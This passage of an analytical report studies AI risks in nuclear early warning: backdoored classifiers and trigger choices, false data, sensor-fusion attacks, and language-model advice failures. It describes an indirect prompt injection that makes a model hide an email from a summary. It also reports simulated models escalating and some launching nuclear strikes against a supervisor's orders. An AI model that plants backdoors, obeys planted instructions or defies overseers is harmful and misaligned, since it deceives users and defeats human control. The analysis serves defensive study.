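Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoor stays undetectable only if inputs containing its trigger are extremely rare in ordinary data. Conditions that occur only in a nuclear attack never appear in ordinary data, so a backdoor triggered by them would meet this requirement and stay inactive through years of normal operation.

Even a trigger that occasionally appeared by chance could stay hidden. Suppose it appeared in one ordinary track in ten million. At 6,500 tracks a month, the Space Force would process 780,000 in ten years, and there would be about a 92% chance that none contained the trigger. If one did, that track would probably be clutter. A filter with a backdoor that makes it label missiles as clutter would label this track correctly, so nobody would notice the backdoor.

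The attacker would still have to choose between a broad trigger and a narrow one, and both have drawbacks. A broad trigger, such as hundreds of launches at once, would need no special preparation on the day of the attack. But a filter that judges each track separately might not detect it, and a test with a simulated mass attack could expose the backdoor. A narrow trigger, such as an unusual pattern of brightness, would probably not appear in a simulation, but the attacker would have to reproduce it on every missile that needed hiding, perhaps years later and after the defenders had retrained the model or changed the sensors. The attacker could not check that the backdoor still worked without risking its discovery.

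### False data in the live system

An attacker who could change the data in transit would not need a backdoor. The false missile counts of June 1980 made crews suspicious partly because the numbers followed no logical pattern. An attacker in control of NORAD's link to the other command posts could have sent plausible numbers.

American officials have warned about cyberattacks on NC3 for more than a decade. In February 2014 Admiral Cecil Haney, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the ageing NC3 system still worked but that "risk to mission success is increasing", partly because of digital threats. Dunnmon (2017), in *Nuclear Command and Control in the Twenty-First Century*, quotes this testimony and notes that it echoed a 2013 report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's own 2014 defence review. These general warnings do not show that anyone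 has put false data into American early-warning systems.

Dunnmon argues that nobody can find every flaw in a large program. At a typical rate of one error per thousand lines, an operating system with 15 million lines would contain about 15,000 errors. Most would not affect security, but an attacker may need only one that does. Dunnmon adds that identifying the source of a cyberattack usually takes weeks, far longer than a nuclear crisis might allow.

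Encryption and digital signatures can protect a data link by showing that a message came from the right computer and that nobody changed it on the way, but they cannot show that the data were true when signed. If an attacker controls the computer, any false data it sends will carry a valid signature.

### How much protection does a closed system give?

Nuclear warning systems are classified and their networks are largely separate from the internet, which is a serious objection to much of the evidence above. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how content that attackers insert into web pages could reach a language model's training data, but editing a web page cannot add a missile track to the Space Force's logs. The concern is greater for a language model used in decision support if its developers started with a commercial model trained on public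 text.

Isolating a system from outside networks makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges even though their control systems were isolated. They also cite the 2020 SolarWinds attack to show the danger of insecure suppliers. They recommend that designers "assume breach", which means planning as if an attacker were already inside. A warning system also has to accept sensor data and software updates, so it can never be completely isolated. The governments with the strongest reasons to corrupt it have intelligence services that could recruit an employee or infiltrate a contractor.

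Provenance records help by documenting where each piece of data came from and who labelled or changed it. Developers can also store a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal any later alteration. Hu and colleagues argue that a model's security depends on the source of its initial training data, because later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. But an accurate record can still describe false data, for example if an adversary staged the event that the satellite recorded. Developers could control the data more tightly by limiting who can add or relabel tracks and having a second person check every label on a real event, which would be practical because real events are so rare.

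Reproducible training guards against a dishonest trainer. A separate team repeats the training with the same data, code and random numbers, and checks that it gets the same model. The customer must also supply the random numbers, or have several parties generate them jointly, because Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone. Repeating the training would not expose poisoned data, since the second team would reproduce the backdoor. It is also less useful when a contractor both designs the training method and carries it out, which is how the Pentagon buys much of its software.

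Inspecting a model directly can reveal some poisoning. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a classifier of military vehicles in radar images that lets researchers measure how much information each part of an image contributes. In a clean model, most of the information came from the vehicle. The researchers then poisoned the data by giving each type of vehicle its own background noise. A model could learn to identify vehicles by that noise, and this kind of measurement could expose the shortcut. A small model with known features, like the Space Force's filter, should be easier to examine this way than a large system assembled from commercial components.

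## Do several independent sensors solve the problem?

An adversary who deceived or corrupted one classifier would still have to contend with the other sensors. The main safeguard in American missile warning is dual phenomenology, in which both infrared satellites and radars confirm an attack. Hart and Goldwater called this a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system.

Checking one sensor against another works because different sensors tend to make different mistakes. The moon set off the radars at Thule in 1960, but it had no exhaust plume for an infrared sensor to detect. The sunlit clouds that caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983 did not show up as missiles on ground radars. A second sensor helps less when the first has correctly detected a launch that is not an attack. When Soviet missiles were launched near the Kuril Islands in March 1980, a second sensor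 could have confirmed that they were real, but not that they were part of an exercise.

### What a second alarm is worth

Take the earlier illustrative system, with one false attack alarm in ten years, 99% detection and a one in a million chance of attack on an ordinary day. Its alarm alone implied about a 0.4% chance of attack. Now add a second sensor with the same error rates. If both raise an alarm on the same day, the probability of an attack is:

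P = (d² × p) / (d² × p + J × (1 − p))

As before, p is the prior and d is the detection rate. J is the probability that both sensors raise a false alarm on the same day. If their errors are independent, J = f², where f is one sensor's daily false-alarm probability. Two false alarms would then coincide about once in 36,500 years, and P would be about 93%.

A common-cause failure is one fault or attack that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Let β be the share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a cause affecting both. Then:

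J = βf + (1 − β)²f²

If β is 1%, the shared cause alone produces a joint false alarm about once in 1,000 years, and P falls to about 26%. The first alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 3,600. A second alarm would do the same if it were independent, but with β at 1% it multiplies the odds by only about 96.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Ordinary day (prior of one in a million) | Crisis day (prior of one in a thousand) |
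|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 97% |
| All | 0.4% | 78% |

Stricter matching, such as requiring the two alarms to occur within 15 minutes of each other, would not remove the problem. Independent false alarms would rarely coincide so closely, so without a common cause P would rise from 93% to about 99.8%. But a fault that sets off both sensors at once would still pass the test, and with β at 1%, P would stay at about 26%.

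Requiring alarms from both sensors also makes missed attacks more likely. If each sensor independently misses 1% of attacks, a system that requires both alarms misses about 2%. Accepting an alarm from either sensor would reduce missed attacks to 0.01%, but would produce about twice as many false alarms as a single sensor. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses came from a shared cause, both would miss about 0.1% of attacks, roughly ten times as many as with independent errors.

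### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed the same false Soviet mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into NORAD's live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Popular accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

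Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memorandum, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But within a minute, officers at the other two centres noticed anomalies, because some sensor data reached them directly. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Forden and colleagues add that leaders examined the satellites' raw data, a standard part of assessing a threat.

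Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. By either account, the cross-check succeeded but took longer than the four minutes Blair's timetable allows before the warning crew's first report.

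Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none of them had. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert. Brown wrote soon after the event and had access to the records, but his department had an interest in reassuring the President.

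### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared but later showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Besides the illogical numbers, they noticed that the sensors had detected nothing and that different command posts were receiving different figures. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watch for submarine missiles, sent data directly to four command posts, including NORAD, which also sent its own analysis to the other three. Only NORAD's messages reported missiles. The direct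 sensor data were incomplete, however, because the radars that would first detect Soviet land-based missiles reported only to NORAD.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages after its computers had analysed the sensor data. While looking for the fault, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration again. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, so the diagnosis was only probable.

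The June alert may also explain a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates writes that a phone call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of a Soviet attack, and that a later call put the number of missiles at 2,200. A minute before he planned to call the President, Brzezinski learned that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of night better, and a fault that turned zeros into 2s could have produced the 2,200 figure.

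### When false data start at the sensor

In both incidents the false data entered downstream of the sensors, so a direct link to the sensors exposed it. In two lesser-known events that happened between those incidents, the false data came from the radar and satellite stations themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March 1980 a computer at a new Pave Paws radar treated a simulated target as real during a test. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and the station sent test data as real.

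Staff recognised both errors quickly, partly because they knew that tests were taking place. A direct link would have carried the same false data, so officers would have had to compare the radar with the satellites. Comparing separate routes from one sensor can expose a processing error, while comparing different sensors can expose an error in one of them. Neither check would necessarily expose a realistic exercise that sent matching simulated data through both sensors.

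### How AI can give sensors a shared weakness

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one account of events. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do this faster and to reduce false alarms. But two sensors with different physics can still share software, data or assumptions, and AI could add common causes in at least four ways:

- One fusion model might read all the sensors. If it misinterprets an unusual combination of signals, or contains a backdoor, there is no second judgement to disagree with it. Its output may still list infrared and radar as two sources.
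- Separate models might learn from the same simulator. If the simulated attacks leave out a certain flight path, both an infrared classifier and a radar classifier may fail to recognise it.
- The models might use common software, such as the same pretrained component or the same program for matching tracks. One faulty update could then affect both.
- The models might share a prior about the adversary. If an intelligence system wrongly estimates that an attack has become a thousand times more likely, both classifiers may lower their cut-offs together. Anyone who then treats their scores as independent evidence will count the same mistaken estimate twice.

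Shanahan similarly warns that errors from a flawed or manipulated model could spread between connected systems in the wider network. Errors in a model outside early warning could therefore affect several warning tools at once if they all relied on its output.

If the Space Force's false-track filter removed a real missile's track before the infrared data split into separate feeds, every command post would lose it, including those with a "direct" link. A radar might still detect the missile minutes later, but a rule that required both sensors would treat the detection as unconfirmed.

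### Attacks on fusion in self-driving cars

The closest public experiments on deceiving sensor fusion involve self-driving cars. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked software that combines data from a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They used the software's internal calculations to shape an object, such as a traffic cone, so that the software would not detect it from either sensor's data. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across the objects and fusion methods tested, and 3D-printed versions also worked with real sensors.

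In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker could mislead software that combines several sensors by deceiving only one of them. The software estimated a car's position from satellite navigation, lidar and motion sensors. It usually corrected false navigation signals, but at times its other inputs became less certain and it gave the false signals more weight. An attacker who waited for such a moment could push the estimated position steadily off course. In simulations with recorded driving data, the best attack settings moved the car off the road at least 97% of the time.

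Neither experiment shows that anyone could fool infrared satellites and radars together. A camera and a lidar both respond to an object's shape, so one altered shape can affect both. A missile's plume and its radar echo have different physical origins, so an adversary would have to imitate or hide each one at matching times and places. The attackers also knew far more about the cars' software than an adversary should know about a classified warning system.

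The second experiment is more relevant to missile warning because it concerns a weakness in how software weighs sensors of unequal quality. In Blair's timetable, infrared data arrive about nine minutes before the radars confirm an attack, and jamming or damage could prolong that gap. During that gap, fusion software that relied more on one sensor when another was unavailable would depend on a single source that an adversary might be able to spoof.

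### Why fusion may still reduce errors

Keeping sensors completely separate also has a drawback. Suppose each sensor scores every track, and missiles score on average three standard deviations higher than clutter (a standard deviation is the typical size of the random variation). One sensor with a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify 6.7% of missiles and 6.7% of clutter.

With two sensors whose random errors are independent, the simplest rule is to report a missile only if both scores exceed a cut-off. If the cut-off were set to make the rates of false alarms and missed missiles equal, each rate would be about 3.5%. If software added the scores and applied one cut-off to the total, each rate would fall to about 1.7%. Adding the scores works better because a very strong signal from one sensor can make up for a weak signal from the other, whereas separate cut-offs ignore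 how far each score is above or below the cut-off.

The advantage could be greater in a large attack, when crews without fusion software would have to match hundreds of infrared and radar tracks within minutes and would make mistakes. A fusion model can therefore reduce total error even if it introduces some new common causes of error. But the gain in this example comes from reducing ordinary random errors, which are easy to measure, while a common cause that appears once in a thousand years might not appear in any test.

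### Keeping an independent path

The American response to the 1979 and 1980 alerts suggests how to gain some of the benefits of fusion without depending on it entirely. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November 1979 alert, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the alert, it got a separate test facility that cost $16 million, according to GAO. The June 1980 alerts led command posts to change how they used the sensor data. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had alerted bomber crews at any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

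The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further in June 1980, when they told commanders not to move forces or raise their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive's collection. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski also described a permanent secure telephone connection between the command centres, which would let staff override a false computer warning more quickly.

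A system with AI could follow the same principle. Designers could keep one infrared path and one radar path outside the fusion model, each with its own software, training data and, where possible, development team. Crews would need to see the tracks as they were before fusion and filtering, and which sensor produced each one. The software could highlight disagreements between the fused and unfused tracks instead of averaging them away. A fused alert could prompt closer attention, but could not by itself count as confirmation from two sensors.

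Testers could look for common causes of failure by introducing one fault, such as a wrong clock setting, a flawed simulator or a false intelligence estimate, into the whole system and counting how many supposedly independent paths fail. Testing each sensor's software alone would miss these shared causes.

Separate paths do not remove every false alarm, and they create disagreements that someone has to resolve. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reports that false events were still occurring in 1985. The IT Law Wiki's summary of a 1986 GAO report notes that the computers at the main command centres did not process and display warning information identically. Such differences could help expose a fault in one computer, but they could also make a real attack look like a malfunction. Human crews are a further check if they have time to compare the paths and are willing to doubt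 the fused result.

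## Can language models be relied on for advice in a nuclear crisis?

Crews who doubt a fused alert need other evidence to judge it, and much of that evidence is text, such as intelligence reports, diplomatic messages and news. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can summarise this material and recommend a response. They would probably influence early warning mainly by changing the prior, the estimated chance of attack before any alarm. In the earlier illustrative system, replacing an ordinary prior with a crisis prior raised the chance that an alarm was real from 0.4% to 78%. A misleading summary could shift a leader's estimate just as far, even if every sensor worked perfectly.

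Nobody outside government knows whether any nuclear command uses language models for advice in a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). These promises do not cover the advice those humans receive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's plan to connect its command networks relies on AI to organise and analyse information, and also includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Developers have also built experimental planning tools such as COA-GPT, which uses a language model to draft military courses of action quickly (*WARBENCH*, 2026).

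### Why advice is harder to check than a track

Evaluators cannot calculate a false-alarm rate for a language model's advice as they could for missile warnings. Someone can usually find out whether a missile track is real, but questions such as whether a President should raise the readiness of the bombers have no agreed answer. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios without marking any answer as correct, partly because even experts can disagree starkly. Evaluators can still check narrower things, such as whether each fact in a summary appears in the source reports and whether the model gives the same recommendation when asked twice.

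A language model's mistakes also look different from the illogical missile counts of June 1980. They usually come in the same fluent prose as its correct statements, so their appearance gives operators little reason to doubt them.

### Invented facts

A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating. This procedure does not check the text against facts, so the model can produce plausible but false details, an error known as hallucination. For example, a summary of troop movements might include a date or a missile unit that appears in none of the source reports.

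Developers can reduce the problem by supplying the source documents and having the model cite a passage for each statement. Someone still has to check that the passage supports the statement. If a briefing contains 40 factual statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 33%. A President with two or three minutes to decide does not have time to check 40 citations.

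Asking a model the same question several times can expose some invented facts, because a model that lacks the answer may invent a different one each time. This check misses mistakes that the model makes every time. No one appears to have published measurements of how often current models invent facts when they summarise the kind of material found in a nuclear crisis.

### Different answers to the same question

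A model can also give different advice in the same situation. One cause is deliberate randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often the model selects something other than the most probable next word. At zero, it always selects the most probable word.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise a President during a fictional US-China crisis over Taiwan. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In each of 20 simulations per model, the researchers collected 20 responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and compared all 190 possible pairs:

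Inconsistency = average of 1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are two responses, and B is a score from about 0 to 1 for how similar they are in meaning. To interpret the result, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Substituting synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took an inconsistency of 0.25 or more as a sign of different meanings.

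All five models gave responses that differed in meaning, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. The score does not measure whether a difference would matter to a President, but when the researchers read the responses, they found recommended courses of action with little or nothing in common. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem, because for most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency at zero than random selection had produced at a temperature of 1.

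Those models are now old. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. (Scale AI also works on language-model decision tools for the US government.) In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers submitted every prompt five times, randomizing the order of the options each time.

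Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Some of this variation may come from the changing order of the options, but that should not affect a dependable adviser either. The study has no human comparison, so it does not show that a group of experts would agree more often.

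Staff could ask a model the same question many times and report how often it gives each answer. This would be better than relying on one answer, but agreement among the answers would not show that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its responses.

### Sensitivity to framing

Officers describing the same crisis will emphasise different things. Jensen and colleagues tested whether such differences affect a model's advice by adding sentences to some prompts stating that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of responses that threatened or used nuclear weapons rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, another Chinese model. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

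The country the model was advising made a larger difference. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option in an average of 31% of responses when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But if the same pattern appeared in a model's predictions of what countries would do, an attack by North Korea could seem more likely without any new evidence. Language may matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

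### Agreement with the user

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human ratings, which makes the chatbots more likely to give answers that people prefer. If people prefer answers that support their own views, a chatbot may learn to agree with its user, a tendency called sycophancy. In a crisis, a leader who already suspected an attack might receive a summary that emphasised the evidence for one.

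A model's agreement is evidence that a leader is right only if the model agrees more often when the leader is right. Suppose it agrees 90% of the time when the leader is right and 80% of the time when the leader is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the leader is right by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A leader who was 50% sure should become only about 53% sure, but might become much more confident because the agreement looks like an independent second opinion.

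None of the experiments on military crises described here measures this effect. Jensen and colleagues came close, but they included a local official's opinion in every prompt about arms control and proliferation, so they could not compare the models' recommendations with and without one. A direct test would have two users state opposite views while giving a model the same reports, and measure how far its assessment moved towards each view.

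### Instructions hidden in the source material

A language model receives its instructions and its source documents as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction that appears in a document. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. It is indirect when the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will process, such as an email or a web page.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers had to make a model take a harmful action and, in almost every scenario, hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email instructed the model to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then received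 a summary that looked normal but lacked the most important item. In a nuclear crisis, an adversary might similarly try to make a model's summary leave out a report that contradicted a false warning.

Success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. The table compares them with figures from the benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026) and from Anthropic's own tests, which VentureBeat reported and Schneier on Security quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

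| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, per attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest) | 0.5% |
| Public competition, per attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest) | 8.5% |
| Anthropic's comparison, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's comparison, within 15 attempts | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Anthropic's comparison, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer screen, one attempt, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
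| Operating a computer screen, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% |
| *INFUSE*, average across models | Several companies' models | 15.4% or 19.6%, depending on the scoring method |

These rates can't be ranked because they use different attacks and units, but they show how much the setting matters. Attackers could deceive Opus 4.6 through a computer screen, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% figure only to 57.1%.

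The best models have become more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figures. Newer models are not always safer, though. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection against AI browsers may never be fully solved.

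Even a low success rate for planted instructions can matter when a system processes a lot of hostile text. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If an adversary planted 300 instructions and each had an independent 0.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 45%. The real chance is probably lower, because repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 15 tries would have been about 3%, but the measured rate was 2%.

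An attack on a classified system would be harder than these tests, because Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the conversation in advance and told them exactly which action to trigger. A real adversary might not know which model a command used. But software used for intelligence work has a weakness that most office software lacks, because it processes text collected from adversaries. A state that suspected someone was intercepting its messages could hide instructions in them.

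Engineers can limit the damage by preventing the model from sending messages or changing files, but it could still omit a report from a summary. Using a second model to check the first helps only if the same attack does not work on both. The competition produced attack strategies that worked on models from several companies, so this check is also vulnerable to common-cause failure.

### Forged video, audio and imagery

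A model can also follow its instructions correctly and still mislead if the material it is given is false. In March 2022 a hacked Ukrainian news site showed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. In June 2023 several Russian stations broadcast a fake address in which President Vladimir Putin appeared to declare martial law and mobilisation. Both governments quickly denied the messages, and neither forgery is known to have affected nuclear forces. But officers would probably treat an announcement of mobilisation as evidence that an attack was more likely.

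Forged media would probably arrive through social media, commercial satellite images or intercepted calls, and affect how officers interpreted a later alarm. They would not enter the infrared or radar data. A government with its own satellites could check a forged picture of missile launchers leaving their base, but only if a satellite passed over before the government had to decide how to respond.

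Repeated reports of the same evidence make the problem worse. Suppose the prior chance of attack is one in a thousand, and a video triples the odds. The chance should rise to about 0.3%. If five news reports describe the same video and a model treats them as independent, it will triple the odds five times, multiplying them by 243, and put the chance at about 20%. Software that traced each report to its original source would help, even if no one could tell that the video was fake.

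Detecting the forgery directly is less dependable. A detector is a trained classifier, so it may fail on forgeries made with a new method, and an adversary can test a forgery on public detectors before releasing it. Leaders who know that forgery is easy may also dismiss a real recording. Images can carry hidden instructions, so one file could be both a forgery and a prompt injection.

### What happened when models played the leaders

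The best-known experiments put models in charge of simulated countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4 Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

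All the models escalated to some degree, often suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions. Nuclear actions made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of all actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for GPT-4 Base. Because a simulation contained hundreds of actions, even GPT-3.5's 0.2% amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation in the scenario without an initial conflict.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a two-move game about a US-China crisis. The game did not include nuclear weapons. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine, so the more capable models were not closer to human behaviour. When the briefing included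 the President's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, protect American ships and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. It may have given more weight to protecting personnel and ships than to avoiding escalation.

The simulated teams also failed to reproduce human disagreement. Their discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing all the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Staff who used such a model to rehearse opposing views might encounter very little disagreement.

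These results come from models that developers have since replaced, and no one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on current ones. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study, designed differently, in which 12 later models, including some built for extended reasoning, also took catastrophic actions in simulations. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a random accident replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive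 one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which the accident rule raised to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and escalated much further in games with one. It lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, and its median peak on a 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. This matters for launch under attack because that decision has a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

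### What a wargame can show

Payne's finding of nuclear use in 95% of games seems to conflict with Jensen and colleagues' finding that every model chose it in under 2% of responses. Part of the difference is that one figure counts games and the other counts responses. A game in Payne's study had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest must come from other differences, such as the models tested, the accident rule and the format. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, while Payne's models competed for territory over many turns, with a memory of their opponents' earlier actions.

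Therefore, neither figure estimates how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. The games have simple rules and invented stakes, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. They also mostly put the model in the leader's place. In a real crisis, people could reject an adviser's recommendation, and none of these experiments measured what those people would do.

Wargames can reveal a model's weaknesses, but good behaviour in a game cannot show that the model is safe to consult about a real attack. If a model becomes far more aggressive when a deadline approaches, even in an artificial game, its restraint in games without deadlines is poor evidence that it will be restrained in a crisis.

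### The case for using them anyway

Rivera and colleagues acknowledge supporters' arguments that language models can process more information than people, work faster and give less emotional advice. Speed is the best supported of these claims. It would help most in a crisis that develops over days, when staff receive more reports than they can read. It would help less after a missile alarm, because the President has only minutes to decide and reading a long summary also takes time.

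A language model could also bring contrary evidence to a leader's attention. In the false alarm that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, a tool could have helped by putting the lack of launch detections at the top of the first report, though a simple display of each sensor's status would have done the same without a language model. A model might be more useful for finding contradictions buried in text, such as a report that a suspicious troop movement was part of an exercise announced weeks earlier.

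There is little evidence for this benefit. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. Payne counts this as a failure to act on a correct warning. The opponent had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war. An officer who read only the prediction would have missed Gemini's warning, but might have found it by asking for reasons to doubt the prediction.

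This suggests a more limited use, in which the model finds passages that count against the current assessment and links to each one, but makes no recommendation. Officers could check those links faster than they could verify a full briefing, and an invented passage would be easy to spot. They would still not know what the model had missed. Evaluators could test the tool by giving teams of officers the same large file of reports, with and without the tool, and hiding in it one genuine report that undermined the case for an attack. Some files should also contain forged items and hidden instructions. The evaluators would record how often each team found the genuine report and how long it took.

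## Will human operators catch the machine's errors?

Officers who check a language model's links, like crews who compare a fused alert with the original tracks, are a second safeguard behind the software. Their value depends on how often they notice when the software is wrong. The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = m × h

The chance that the machine and the human both fail is the machine's error rate multiplied by the chance that the human fails when the machine is wrong. Suppose software misses 1% of missiles, and a crew working alone misses 5% of all missiles but half of those that the software missed. Both would then miss one missile in 200. Multiplying 1% by 5% would give only one in 2,000, because the 5% is the crew's failure rate on all missiles, not just the ones that the software missed.

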